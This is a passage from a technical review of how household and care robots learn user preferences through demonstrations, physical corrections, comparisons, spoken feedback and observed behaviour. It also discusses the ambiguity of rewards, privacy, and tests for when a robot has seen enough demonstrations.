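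They tested both on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering over 100,000 miles. On trips held back for testing, their model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's actual route, compared with 77.3% for the action-based model and 72.4% for a model that assumed drivers take the fastest route. Learning the drivers' preferences therefore made more difference than the choice between the two models that learned them. However, the learned weights described the drivers collectively, and a household will not provide as much data as these 13,000 trips. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a later refinement for settings where actions have uncertain results, and call it the most popular form of the method.

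### Why many rewards fit the same behaviour

The ambiguity remains however much data the robot collects. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats a source of data as a function that turns the user's true reward into observable behaviour. If two rewards produce the same behaviour, observation cannot distinguish them, even when people are noisily rational.

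One family of such rewards comes from *potential shaping*. Suppose the robot gives itself 4 points for entering the hallway and deducts 4 when it leaves. In general, it assigns each state a number $\Phi(s)$ and adds the change in that number to the reward for every move. Over a whole trip, the extra points are

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \left[\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

The intermediate terms cancel, and every coffee trip starts in the kitchen and ends at the user's chair, so each route gets the same total bonus and the ranking of routes doesn't change. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, with fixed starting conditions and fixed effects of actions, the reward is ambiguous in only two ways, through potential shaping and through changes to the reward in situations the demonstrator never reaches.

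Neither kind does any harm while the robot keeps doing the same job in the same home. But suppose the user tells it to wait wherever is most convenient until they call. Trips no longer all end at the same place, so a robot that gives the hallway 4 extra points may wait there and block a wheelchair. And if no demonstration passed the stove, the robot has no evidence about whether it may carry coffee past it.

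*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) notes that designers commonly remove the ambiguity by adding assumptions until only one reward is left. These assumptions don't ensure that the remaining reward is correct, and neither did the tie-breaking rule in the coffee example. The paper adds that different kinds of data may carry complementary information, which is a good reason to collect more than demonstrations.

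### When people don't demonstrate what they want

Demonstrations also require the user to do the task, or to guide a robot arm through it, and many people who need a care robot can do neither. A demonstration does cover every feature of the task at once, but it may be a poor record of what the person wants.

Hertel, Nguyen and Cabrera (2026) studied how people want a robot to perform household tasks, in a study of 10 people and then another of 20. Participants demonstrated a task, such as putting a dish into a dishwasher, and then used a graphical interface to explore different ways the robot could perform it. When they moved to a new task, such as closing the dishwasher, the robot tried to reuse what it had learned. Preferences differed between people and between tasks, especially in how smooth the motion should be.

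*Automatic estimation and evaluation of multi-objective human preferences for learning from demonstration*, a news release from the study's publisher, ELSP, reports that participants wanted the robot to move much more smoothly than they had moved themselves. A robot that assumed their demonstrations showed what they preferred would conclude that they liked jerky movement, or at least didn't mind it. More demonstrations would strengthen this conclusion, because the error is in the same direction every time. The study covered only short tasks with a robot arm, so it doesn't show whether preferences about, say, reminders also vary this much from task to task. If they do, a robot will have to learn much more about each user than a single set of weights.

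### Physical corrections

Correcting a robot takes less effort than showing it the whole task. If a robot arm is carrying a mug too high, the person can push it down. Most arms respond to a push like a spring, giving way and then returning to the planned path, so the person has to keep pushing. In *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues (2017) treated the push as evidence that the robot's weights were wrong.

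Their method first turns the push into a path. It bends the robot's planned path $\xi_R$ in the direction of the force, smoothly, so that nearby points move too, and takes the result, $\xi_H$, as the path the person intended. It then compares the feature totals of the two paths and shifts the weights:

$$\hat{\mathbf{w}}_{t+1} = \hat{\mathbf{w}}_t + \alpha\left[\Phi(\xi_H) - \Phi(\xi_R)\right].$$

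Here $\Phi(\xi)$ is the feature totals along a path, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. If the bent path stays further from the laptop, the weight on distance from the laptop goes up. The robot then replans the rest of its path with the new weights. The rule follows from a version of the noisily rational model in which people also dislike effort, so the robot treats the bent path as better than its original one, but not necessarily ideal.

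To run this quickly enough, the robot keeps only its best estimate of the weights and discards the rest of the distribution. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, found that such a robot performed only slightly worse in a simple simulation, with a normalized regret of 0.62 compared with 0.55 for a robot that tracked its uncertainty. But without the distribution, the robot can't directly measure how unsure it is, so it has no basis for deciding when to ask a question.

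Ten people then corrected a real robot arm that was tilting a cup, carrying it too high or moving it over a laptop. They used significantly less force and interaction time with the learning arm than with the usual springy arm, and the learning arm did the tasks better. On a 7-point scale, participants gave it 5.1 for understanding what they wanted, against 1.7 for the springy arm. They did not find it more predictable (4.7 against 4.9). One remarked that after a hard push "sometimes it would seem to fall into another mode". The researchers chose the objective for each task and showed participants the desired path beforehand. The study therefore shows that people can communicate a known objective by pushing the arm, but provides little evidence about how well they can express their own wishes.

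Pushing an arm with seven joints is also imprecise. Someone who wants the cup lower may tilt it by accident, and the update rule treats the tilt as intentional. Even a precise push can mislead the rule. In the coffee example, a correction from route A to route B avoids the laptop but adds two minutes, so the rule lowers the penalty for waiting. Losey and colleagues avoided this mistake by holding the weight on path length fixed. To address other unintended changes, they tried updating only the feature that a push had changed most.

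In a study with 12 people, this one-at-a-time rule caused fewer updates in the wrong direction. When both the cup's angle and its height were wrong, it also led to more accurate final weights. When only the height was wrong, it helped keep the angle's weight correct but made the height's weight less accurate. The force people used and the time they spent did not differ significantly. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) addresses another simplifying assumption, that each push is independent. People often push a second time to finish or undo the first correction.

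A correction takes the user a moment of effort, but they have to be watching, within reach and strong enough to move the arm. It shows which way the weights should change, and only for whatever looks wrong at that moment. If the user pushes the arm because of a feature that isn't on the robot's list, the rule adjusts some other weight instead, a fault discussed in a later section.

### Asking the user to compare

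Comparisons require the least skill from the user. The robot shows two or more ways of doing something, and the user picks one or ranks them all. The noisily rational model treats a ranking as a series of picks, first the best option, then the best of those that remain, and so on. The robot multiplies the probabilities of these picks to get the probability of the whole ranking.

Rankings can reveal preferences that ordinary behaviour doesn't. A user who ranks the coffee routes B, A, C tells the robot that, allowing for some noise, the laptop penalty lies between 2 and 9. To learn this from the user's behaviour, the robot would have to wait for something to block route B.

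It matters a great deal which options the robot shows. Take the two hypotheses again, a laptop penalty of 5 or of 0. A choice between B and C is useless, because neither route passes the laptop and both hypotheses predict the same answer. A choice between A and B is nearly ideal. The usual measure is *information gain*, the amount by which the answer should reduce the robot's uncertainty:

$$\text{gain} = H(\text{answer}) - \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{w}}\left[H(\text{answer} \mid \mathbf{w})\right].$$

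Here $H$ is entropy, and the second term averages over the robot's hypotheses. The gain is high when the robot can't predict the answer but a user who knew their own weights would find the question easy. With $\beta = 1$, asking the user to choose between A and B gains the robot about 0.6 of the 1 bit needed to decide between two equally likely hypotheses.

Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Improving through Interaction* that the most informative options to show a user are ones the robot currently scores as equal, so they are rarely the ones it scores highest. The options therefore don't get better as the robot's estimate of the user's preferences improves. The user sees one mediocre motion after another and concludes that the robot isn't learning.

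An older search method, CMA-ES, has the reverse problem. It keeps a cloud of candidate behaviours, shows the user a few, moves the centre of the cloud towards the ones they rank highly, and stretches it in promising directions. The options improve, but they look alike because they come from the same small region, so people rank them inconsistently. Dennler and colleagues combined the two ideas in CMA-ES-IG. It draws many candidates from the cloud, sorts them into as many clusters as there are options to show, and shows the centre of each cluster. The robot then uses the user's ranking to update both the cloud and its estimate of the weights.

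The experiments began with simulations in which 100 artificial users each ranked four options 30 times. Similarity in the table is the cosine similarity between the estimated and true weights, where 1 is perfect. Similarity and regret are averages over the whole session.

| Method | Similarity, 4 features | Similarity, 32 features | Regret, 4 features | Regret, 32 features | Time to compute a question, 32 features |
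|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES-IG | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.27 | 1.45 | 5.3 ms |
| CMA-ES | 0.91 | 0.46 | 0.16 | 1.88 | 0.2 ms |
| Information gain | 0.93 | 0.37 | 0.12 | 2.12 | 6,256 ms |

With 4 features, CMA-ES-IG was the least accurate of the three methods, and with 32 it was the most accurate. On average, it showed better options than the other two at every number of features tested. Dennler and colleagues report that in four further simulations (landing a spacecraft, driving, and designing a robot's face and voice), its accuracy was within 0.03 of the other methods. This doesn't seem to fit their averages for the voice task, where CMA-ES-IG had a similarity of 0.80 and information gain had 0.85.

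Fourteen people aged 19 to 32 then taught two physical robots by ranking three motions at a time. One robot was an arm that handed them a marker, cup or spoon, and the other was a small tabletop robot that made happy, sad or angry gestures. On scales from 0 to 8, participants rated CMA-ES-IG 5.2 for adapting to them, compared with 4.7 for CMA-ES and 4.5 for information gain. They rated its ease of use 5.5, which was significantly higher than the rating for CMA-ES (4.9) but not significantly higher than that for information gain (5.1). When they ranked the methods from 0 (worst) to 2 (best), CMA-ES-IG averaged 1.48, CMA-ES 0.89 and information gain 0.63.

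These are all measures of how teaching the robot felt. Dennler and colleagues couldn't observe the participants' true preferences, so they couldn't check which method had learned them best. The robots used 4 and 6 learned features. Information gain had been more accurate in that range in the first simulations, yet participants liked it least. People's sense that a robot is learning may therefore be a poor guide to how much it has learned. Their experience still matters for accuracy, because a robot won't learn much if people give up after five questions. The participants were university students, and Dennler and colleagues say that people with limited mobility should be studied next.

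Comparisons require the user's attention. Each handover took 9 seconds, so 30 rankings of four handovers would take 18 minutes to watch. An answer to a two-way question gives at most 1 bit of information, and a ranking of three options gives at most about 2.6 bits. The user also has to judge motions from a few examples, possibly without having experienced any of them in daily use.

### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

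In all of these methods, the robot makes assumptions about how the person behaves, but the person may also be thinking about the robot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe this situation as *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, a game with two players, a human and a robot. Both get the same reward, which depends on the human's preferences, but only the human knows them. The robot's goal, fixed from the start, is to get the human whatever the human values. If it sees someone make coffee every morning, it should learn to bring them coffee rather than to want coffee for itself.

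The shared reward gives the human a reason to teach, so the best demonstration is not always the best way to do the task. In one example, the human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple. The robot watches and can then make 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to the human and a staple 0.51. A human who ignored the robot would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would infer a clear preference for staples and make 90, worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each instead, their two items are worth 0.02 less, but a robot that expects to be taught will make 50 of each, worth 50.

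Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on simulated navigation tasks with 500 randomly drawn reward functions. The robot had lower regret when the demonstrator took an informative path through several good areas than when they went straight to the best one and stayed there. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presents a much faster way to solve such games that also doesn't require the human to be perfectly rational. The simulated humans again taught the robot, and it obtained more reward for them when it interpreted their actions as teaching.

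These gains depend on the person and the robot each knowing what the other is doing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' solution assumes that the two can agree on a strategy beforehand, which they acknowledge is infeasible with real people. A robot that expects teaching can misread ordinary behaviour. If a man with dementia takes the long way round to the living room because he has lost track of where he was going, the robot may mistake his route for a lesson about laptops.

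Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that the best approach is to design machines that "provably converge to the right purpose as they go along". Such a proof would be valuable, but it wouldn't show whether the robot in a family's kitchen has converged yet. It would also depend on the assumptions that the true reward is among those the robot considers, that the robot's model of the person is right, and that the person keeps doing things that distinguish the remaining possibilities. A robot's confidence can't establish that these assumptions hold. In the example of the distracted user, the robot was wrong despite being more than 99.9% sure, and on average each further cup would have made it surer. Offering it the choice between routes A and B and comparing its answer with the user's would have revealed the mistake at once.

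## Learning from spoken requests and everyday behaviour

Many people who need a care robot can't demonstrate a task by guiding the robot's arm through it. Even for those who can, hand-guiding is physically demanding, takes skill and can be slow, according to the survey *Towards Forceful Robotic Foundation Models* (2025). *How Should We Teach Robots?* (2026) compared hand-guiding with a joystick and with hand gestures, and found that hand-guiding was the most efficient. The joystick worked less well when users had to coordinate several movements and rotations at once. Gestures don't require touching the arm, but the tracking was not yet reliable enough.

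Someone other than the user could demonstrate the task. *Longitudinal Robot Learning from Demonstration with Care Providers in a Home Environment* (Moorman, Schalkwyk and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned study in which professionals and relatives who care for older adults will teach a pair of robot arms over up to three visits to a home. The study has no results yet, but it should show how well non-experts can teach a robot without an expert present. However, a carer's demonstrations show how the carer would do the task, which may not be how the user wants it done. Other researchers have therefore looked for evidence that users themselves can provide with little extra effort.

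### Learning which tasks someone hands over

A request such as "help me with the laundry" can mean many things. *PARAssist* (Aliasghari and Nejat, 2026) describes a robot that interprets such requests by comparing the tasks a person does alone with the tasks they hand over.

The robot first observes the user through a small vision-language model, which records where they are and what they are doing every 2.5 seconds and infers the wider activity, such as cooking, every 25 seconds. After the activity ends, a larger model, GPT-5.4, uses five images from it to rate what the task demanded of the person. It rates each of 15 criteria from standard capacity assessments, including reaching overhead, bending, grip strength and memory, as low, medium or high.

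Each of these rated tasks becomes a training example with the label 0, for "did it alone". When the user asks the robot to do something, the model rates that task too, as if the user had done it, and the example gets the label 1. A logistic regression, which is a simple classifier, then learns from the past week's examples. With the ratings converted to numbers $d_k$ (0, 1 or 2), the preference score of a task is

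$$PS = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + \sum_k w_k d_k)}}.$$

The weight $w_k$ is positive if the user tends to hand over tasks with that demand, and $b$ sets the score of a task with none of these demands. When the user makes a vague request, GPT-5.4 proposes 10 candidate tasks based on the current image, the user's recent activities and their earlier requests, and gives each a relevance score. The robot multiplies relevance by preference and offers the highest-scoring candidates as questions.

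Suppose a robot has learned only that its user hands over tasks that involve reaching high, with $b = -2$ and a weight of 2 on reaching. The user asks for help with the laundry.

| Candidate | Relevance | Reaching | Preference | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get the detergent down from a high shelf | 0.7 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.62 |
| Press start on the washer | 0.9 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Get spare blankets down from the wardrobe | 0.1 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.09 |

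The detergent ranks first because both its scores are reasonably high. Pressing start is more relevant, but this user does that sort of thing alone.

The balance between the two scores also depends on how many solo examples the robot keeps for training, which has nothing to do with the user. People do far more tasks than they delegate, so PARAssist randomly discards some of the solo examples. Suppose this user did nine tasks alone for every request, and the scores above come from a robot that kept equal numbers of each. If it had kept everything, the odds of a request would be nine times lower, and the preference scores would be about 0.45 and 0.015, which would put the blankets second, ahead of the washer.

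### How well PARAssist works

Aliasghari and Nejat tested the system on videos of a person doing household activities. In each of three scenarios, the person did some tasks alone and made eight clear requests. The requests differed from the solo tasks in one main demand, which was reaching high, bending down or lifting something heavy. The person then opened the washer, pressed some buttons and asked for help with the laundry. A suggestion succeeded if it involved the right demand and helped start the washer.

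At least one of the top two suggestions succeeded in 9 of 10 trials for reaching and in all 10 for both bending and lifting. Generating the candidates took about a minute, which is a long time for someone to wait at a washing machine. With less reasoning it took 20 to 24 seconds, but successes fell to 8 for reaching and 7 for lifting, while bending stayed at 10.

The researchers then removed parts of the system. Without the preference score, neither of the top two suggestions involved the right demand in 7 of the reaching trials and 6 of the lifting trials. Without the relevance score, the first suggestion in 4 of the reaching trials did nothing to get the washer started. Removing the user's history had the same effect. The perfect score in the bending scenario is weaker evidence than it appears, because the right answer was to pick up a sock that lay in plain view.

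PARAssist also ran on a physical robot, in a test where a member of the research team played a university receptionist. After the receptionist had delegated tasks that required long walks, the robot took a vague request for an announcement to mean one in the distant classroom.

These tests show that the system can find a pattern that the researchers built into the data. The researchers have not yet run a study with users, so nobody has compared the suggestions with what a real person meant. Real requests will also be messier than the test data. If every heavy object a woman asks for help with is on a high shelf, the classifier can't tell whether she minds the lifting or the reaching. The 15 criteria also cover only demands on the body, senses or mind. If someone hands over the ironing because it's boring, the classifier will have to attribute that to standing or grip strength, which is another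 case of the missing-feature problem.

### Turning spoken feedback into fixed rules

In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026) worked with people who have paralysis. Their system directly turns what a person says after watching the robot into rules that set how fast it moves, how often it notifies the user and how much distance it keeps. FLEX instead used spoken corrections to edit a robot's features.

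A language model first sorts the person's remarks and background into the categories of the Occupational Therapy Practice Framework, a clinical standard. For each phase of the task, it then writes a default setting, any exceptions and the reason for each. For example, the robot might keep a medium distance by default but a large one when approaching the user's side, because the user felt uncomfortable having it in their personal space.

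Next, the model converts these statements into decision trees made of yes/no questions, one tree for each setting. For example, the robot keeps a large distance if it is approaching the user's side and a medium distance if not. Because a language model may write different trees each time, the system repeats the whole process 10 times. A second model scores the results on whether each question tests a single condition, has two distinct branches and always leads to a permitted setting. The system uses the best set of trees, or calls for human review if none is perfect.

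A person can trace every path through such a tree before the robot runs it. However, the second model checks only the tree's structure. If a user objected to the robot approaching from the left, a tree that mentioned only "the user's side" could still receive the top score. Like weights on features, the trees also leave out the user's reasons.

Ten adults with partial or complete paralysis, whose average age was 45, watched videos of a Stretch 3 robot fetching things in a kitchen. A hidden operator controlled the robot's arm. Each participant then expressed their preferences in three ways.

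| Method | Average time | What participants did |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | 4 min 10 s | Chose settings for seven situations |
| Spoken or typed feedback | 6 min 16 s | Gave 4 to 226 words, 73 on average |
| Pairwise comparisons | Stopped at 30 min | Finished about 41 of 153 |

Open feedback was less of a burden than the comparisons on every measure of a standard workload scale. It was also less mentally and physically demanding than the questionnaire, though it took two minutes longer.

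The comparison method was a weak baseline because it asked about every pair. At the participants' pace, answering all 153 questions would have taken nearly two hours. The methods in the previous section ask fewer questions by choosing informative ones. Shankar and colleagues argue that even those methods would demand too much of these users, but they didn't test one. They also wanted a method that allows for circular preferences. Their example is a person who prefers fast robots to slow ones and silent robots to talkative ones, but dislikes a fast, silent robot because it startles them. That person can still rank all four combinations consistently, with fast and silent last, so the example doesn't require asking about every pair.

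The evidence for the rules is encouraging but indirect. Two experts traced all 42 of the model's statements into the trees and found no errors. Participants mostly agreed that the settings suited them, and three occupational therapists judged the rules safe and faithful to what people had said. But Shankar and colleagues have not yet run the rules on a physical robot or compared them with those the other two methods would produce. All the participants could speak or type, and their average cognitive score was 33.9 out of 35, so the study provides no evidence about people with dementia. The therapists also noted that the rules don't adapt over time. For example, they don't reduce notifications as the user gets used to the robot.

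### Inferring household preferences from natural behaviour

Both the questionnaire and the comparisons ask people to imagine living with a robot. Newman (2024), in *Assistive value alignment using in-situ naturalistic human behaviors*, argues that their answers may not match what they want during a task. Newman proposes that robots learn from what people do anyway, such as where they look, how they lay a table and which objects they move after the robot has put them down.

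In one study, a model learned to recognise five patterns of eye and joystick movement in people steering a robot arm. It was right about 70% of the time, while always guessing the most common pattern would have been right 24% of the time. It did much worse on people who were not in its training data, so a model of people in general may not fit a particular user.

*DegustaBot* (Newman, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) studies a task closer to housework, setting a table. Online, 199 people each laid five tables by dragging plates, cups and cutlery into place. The researchers gave a vision-language model some of a person's arrangements and had it predict another. The thesis extends this work and measures how far each predicted layout was from the real one, ignoring any shift or rotation of the whole arrangement.

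| Source of the layout | Within 0.01 | Within 0.05 | Within 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same person, restoring their own layout after it was disturbed | 12% | 79% | 92% |
| A copy of one of the person's other layouts | 6% | 59% | 75% |
| DegustaBot, vision version | 4% | 48% | 67% |
| Another person, shown the same examples | 1% | 43% | 67% |

DegustaBot did about as well as a human stranger, but copying an earlier layout worked better than either. The copy had exact object positions, which DegustaBot had to read from images. Choosing the right objects was harder. One version picked the exact object 3.7% of the time with no examples, about the same as guessing at random among 25, and 8.9% of the time with four examples. Like the FLEX results, these come from GPT-4o.

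It's also unclear whether distance is the right thing to measure. When Newman disturbed a layout at random by up to 0.05, only 30% of people still found it acceptable, compared with 97% when the disturbance was structured. People evidently cared about something that distance doesn't capture.

Newman's other main method learns from corrections. The user hands the robot an object, the robot puts it somewhere, and the user moves it if the place is wrong. After a correction, the robot lowers its score for the place it chose and raises its score for the place the user chose. A large model, trained on many simulated users, supplies the starting scores. Updating the scores takes about 1,250 arithmetic operations for 25 objects and 25 places, compared with roughly 400 million for retraining the large model.

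Before adapting to the individual user, the robot chose the right place 77% of the time with 5 objects and 5 places, 67% with 10 of each and 41% with 25 of each. When a user's preference changed halfway through, this method lost the least accuracy at first, but in the largest setting it recovered more slowly than the retrained model. All the users were simulated, and *Bootstrapping Linear Models for Fast Online Adaptation in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2024), the paper on which this part of the thesis is based, leaves studies with real people to future work.

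### When the robot acts on what it has seen

A robot that learns routines by watching could start helping without being asked, but its help would then change the behaviour it learns from. If the robot puts a cereal bowl in the wrong place and the user moves it back, both moves enter the record that the robot trains on. In *Robots That Take Initiative*, Patel and Chernova (2026) tested how much this matters in three simulated households. Two existing methods, SLaTe-PRO and STREAK, had scored 0.63 and 0.68 out of 1 at predicting which objects people would move next in recorded data. When a simulated user could react to the robot, the scores fell to 0.22 and 0.002.

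The table shows the percentage of the user's actions that each robot saved, after subtracting the extra actions needed to undo its mistakes. The scripted user never responds to the robot directly and carries on with the usual routine.

| Method | Reacting user | Scripted user |
|---|---|---|
| GAP (Patel and Chernova's method) | 17.7% | 30.8% |
| SLaTe-PRO | 2.1% | 16.6% |
| STREAK | −159.9% | 20.3% |
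| Language model alone | −174.5% | 19.5% |
| Robot that knows the user's next moves | 44.4% | 51.3% |

A score of −174.5% means the user performs about 2.7 times as many actions as they would without a robot. GAP avoids this partly by grouping actions into goals, such as making breakfast, and partly by tracking which of its placements the user undoes. The gap between the columns shows how much the scores depend on the simulated user. In the first column, that user is a language model, GPT-4o-mini. Patel and Chernova call for studies with real people to check the results.

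### Why people do things alone

PARAssist treats a task done alone as evidence that the person doesn't want help with it, which isn't always true. In *Perceptions of In-home Monitoring Technology for Activities of Daily Living*, Camp, Johnston and colleagues (2022) interviewed 33 people in the UK aged 55 and over, 12 of whom linked managing their daily activities to pride and dignity. In *Why do older adults living alone in cities cease seeking assistance?*, older people in Chinese cities said they wanted independence despite hardship, and didn't want to burden family or bother outsiders. *Help-Seeking Behaviors Among Older Adults*, a review, found a similar reluctance to seek help, but also found that people accept help when they see it as a way to stay independent.

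Others have nobody to ask. Garcia-Davis, Hlaing and colleagues (2025) surveyed 7,424 older US veterans in *The Epidemiology of the Long-Term Care Needs and Unmet Needs*. Among those who had difficulty with daily activities, 32% needed more help than they got. Sands, Khan and Du (2023) found that the figure was 20% for older Americans living at home who have difficulty with mobility or self-care, in *Risks and Health Outcomes of New Onset of Unmet Needs*.

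The robot can't tell these cases apart from its records. Suppose one man would like help with 8 out of 10 tasks that involve bending, but is embarrassed and asks only a quarter of the times he wants it. Another wants help with 2 out of 10 and always asks. Both make 2 requests and do 8 tasks alone, so PARAssist would learn the same weight for both, however many weeks it watched them. The robot could offer help with a few bending tasks and see whether the user accepts, although the embarrassed man may refuse those offers.

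For PARAssist the consequences are fairly mild, since it waits for a request and lets the user choose from its suggestions. A robot that acts unasked can do more harm. Patel and Chernova's measure counts every action the user skips as a saving, even one the user may enjoy, such as watering the plants. Newman acknowledges a related limit, that methods based on behaviour probably lean towards what a person is doing right now rather than their higher-level values. A later section discusses whether habits reveal a person's interests.

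### What language models assume

When a language model lacks data about a user, it relies on what is typical. The language model in Patel and Chernova's test had up to 14 days of data on the household's activity and still created more work than it saved. PARAssist builds some common assumptions into its ratings. Its instructions classify anything under about 1 kg as light, so a teaspoon and a 900-gram saucepan get the same strength rating, even for a user with severe arthritis who can lift only the teaspoon.

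It isn't always clear how much a model should assume. The therapists in Shankar and colleagues' study marked the system down slightly because it didn't adjust the robot to suit a person's diagnosis before the person had said anything. A therapist might reasonably make that adjustment, but people with the same diagnosis can want quite different things, and users will find it hard to notice and correct a default that nobody mentioned.

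### The cost of being watched

At one observation every 2.5 seconds, PARAssist would make about 20,000 over a 14-hour day. It keeps images as well as notes, and can transcribe the user's conversations with other people. The small model ran on the researchers' own computer, but the rating step uses an OpenAI model, so some pictures of the user at home would go to an outside company.

Consent is hard to settle permanently. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026) points out that the user's cognition may change, staff rotate and relatives visit. It recommends cautious defaults and simple ways to pause or narrow the sensing. Some people feel safer when a system monitors them. In *Is it always watching?* (2025), most respondents had few or no privacy concerns about buying a social robot for themselves, and they thought the benefits for older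 people outweighed the potential harms. The stakeholders in *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* put privacy ahead of personalised conversation, partly because they didn't trust the robot to handle family matters well. Camp and colleagues' younger group, aged 55 to 69, preferred sensors in the home to wearable ones, but didn't want them until daily life became a struggle. A robot installed then would have no record of how the person lived before.

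A robot's inferences may be more sensitive than its recordings. Disabled participants in *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* (2026) wanted a robot to learn their needs, such as how small to cut their food, and suggested a "teaching mode" in which they could show it, but they didn't want it to learn about their disabilities. PARAssist's weights come close to listing a person's disabilities, since a large weight on memory or bending suggests that the person finds it hard. Shankar and colleagues' system also starts from a diagnosis, but the person supplies it in an interview. Their method took about six minutes of each participant's time and needed no cameras in the home, though its rules will stay the same until someone asks the person again.

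## Having the robot report what it has learned and where it is unsure

A user who has shown a robot how to carry coffee three times can't easily tell whether a fourth demonstration would help. The user may not find out by watching the robot, because a robot with the wrong reward weights can choose well for months in an uncluttered house. But the robot can track which reward functions still fit what it has seen. It can use this to work out whether it has had enough demonstrations, to name a feature it hasn't learned properly, or to present its learned reward for the user to accept or reject.

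### When the robot has seen enough

*Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Trinh, Chen and Brown, 2024) calls a set of demonstrations sufficient when the robot is confident that its regret is low. The robot doesn't know the user's reward function, so it can't compute its true regret. Instead, it uses Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning to infer a distribution over reward functions, draws samples from it, and calculates what its regret would be if each sample were the true reward function.

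Raw regret depends on the scale of the reward, so Trinh and colleagues divide it by the regret of a robot that acts at random:

$$\text{normalized regret} = \frac{V_R^* - V_R^{\pi}}{V_R^* - V_R^{\text{rand}}}.$$

On this scale, 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than random. In the coffee example, picking one of the three routes at random scores −6.33 on average, which is 3.33 below the best route's score of −3. Route A's regret of 3 therefore becomes 3/3.33, or 0.9. Like the normalized reward in the FLEX experiments, this number depends on how bad the alternatives are.

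The scores in this formula are also averages over the situations the robot may start from. That makes the standard weaker than $\epsilon$-value alignment, because a robot could pass while doing badly in rare situations.

After each demonstration, the robot updates its distribution over rewards and plans the best policy for the most probable one. It then samples rewards from the distribution and calculates the policy's normalized regret under each. It stops asking for demonstrations when a high quantile of these regrets is below a threshold the user has set. People in finance call such a quantile *value-at-risk*. At the 0.95 level, the robot's own distribution implies a 95% chance that its regret is below this value.

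A limited number of samples gives only a rough idea of where that quantile lies. With 100 samples, the obvious estimate is the 95th smallest regret, but this is too low more often than not. It reaches the true quantile with a probability of only 0.38. The robot therefore uses a value further up the list. If the samples are independent, each one falls below the true quantile with probability 0.95. The 99th smallest regret is too low only if at least 99 of the 100 samples fall below the quantile, so the chance that it is high enough is

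$$1 - 100 \times 0.95^{99} \times 0.05 - 0.95^{100} \approx 0.96.$$

The 98th smallest would have only a 0.88 probability of being high enough. (A formula in the paper's main text gives 98, but the algorithm in its appendix gives 99.) The robot's sampler produces each reward by adjusting the one before, so its samples aren't independent, and 100 of them support a somewhat weaker claim than 100 independent samples would.

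Suppose a bookcase now permanently blocks route B. The robot plans to take A because the most probable laptop penalty is 5, but C would be better if the penalty were above 9. With only two routes, the wrong one always has a normalized regret of 2, because its score is twice as far from the best score as the average score of a random choice is. If 3 of the 100 sampled penalties are above 9, the sorted list of regrets has 97 zeros followed by three 2s. The 99th value is 2, so the robot asks for another demonstration. It stops asking once no more than one sample is above 9.

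### How well the stopping test works

Trinh and colleagues compared this test with two simpler rules. Under the convergence rule, the robot stops when its policy hasn't changed for several demonstrations in a row. Under the validation rule, it sets aside one in every few demonstrations and stops when its policy reproduces all the ones it set aside.

The main measure was the F1 score, which penalizes both stopping too early and failing to stop in time, and is 1 for a perfect record. In two simulations with a limited number of states, a grid and a road, the regret test scored close to 1 at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.5. The validation rule was about as accurate but needed considerably more demonstrations, because the robot couldn't learn from the ones set aside for validation. The convergence rule stopped slightly sooner than the regret test but was wrong much more often, since a policy may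 stop changing just because the last few demonstrations all showed the same thing. In two continuous simulations, landing a spacecraft and steering around lava, the regret test needed fewer demonstrations than either rule.

Older guarantees are so conservative that they require far more demonstrations than a household could provide. The bound from Abbeel and Ng's apprenticeship learning would require 64,963 demonstrations to reach a threshold of 0.5, and 1.6 million to reach 0.1.

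The robot can also request its next demonstration at the state with the highest value-at-risk, which reduced the number of states the simulated user had to demonstrate by about 13%. In another variant, a robot that comes with a safe default policy can stop asking for demonstrations once it is confident that its learned policy beats the default by a set percentage. A family may find it easier to choose that percentage than to decide how much regret they can tolerate.

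Eleven people, recruited on a university campus, then taught simulated agents through a web page without knowing which rule was in use. They rated from 1 to 5 how well the final policy matched what they intended.

| Measure | Regret test | Convergence rule | Validation rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of states demonstrated, grid | 22% | 45% | 64% |
| Share of states demonstrated, driving | 25% | 69% | 60% |
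| Rating, grid | 4.31 | 3.47 | 4.00 |
| Rating, driving | 4.15 | 3.00 | 4.00 |

The regret test required significantly fewer demonstrations in both tasks, but the ratings did not differ significantly. At the same threshold, the participants needed over 60% fewer demonstrations than the simulated users had. Trinh and colleagues suspect that people picked informative examples, whereas the simulated users picked states at random.

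People also chose suboptimal actions in about 14% of the demonstrations on the grid and 8% of those in the driving task. In the driving task, participants had written down the reward weights themselves, so people don't always follow even a reward function they have just made up. In simulation, the test stayed over 95% accurate until about 30% of the demonstrations were suboptimal, and it rarely stopped too early until about 20% were.

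### Why neglect looks like indifference

The user learns from the stopping test whether to continue, but not what they have failed to convey. Someone who concentrates on keeping the cup upright may move it past the laptop at a different distance each time. The robot can't tell whether they don't care how close the cup gets to the laptop or weren't thinking about it.

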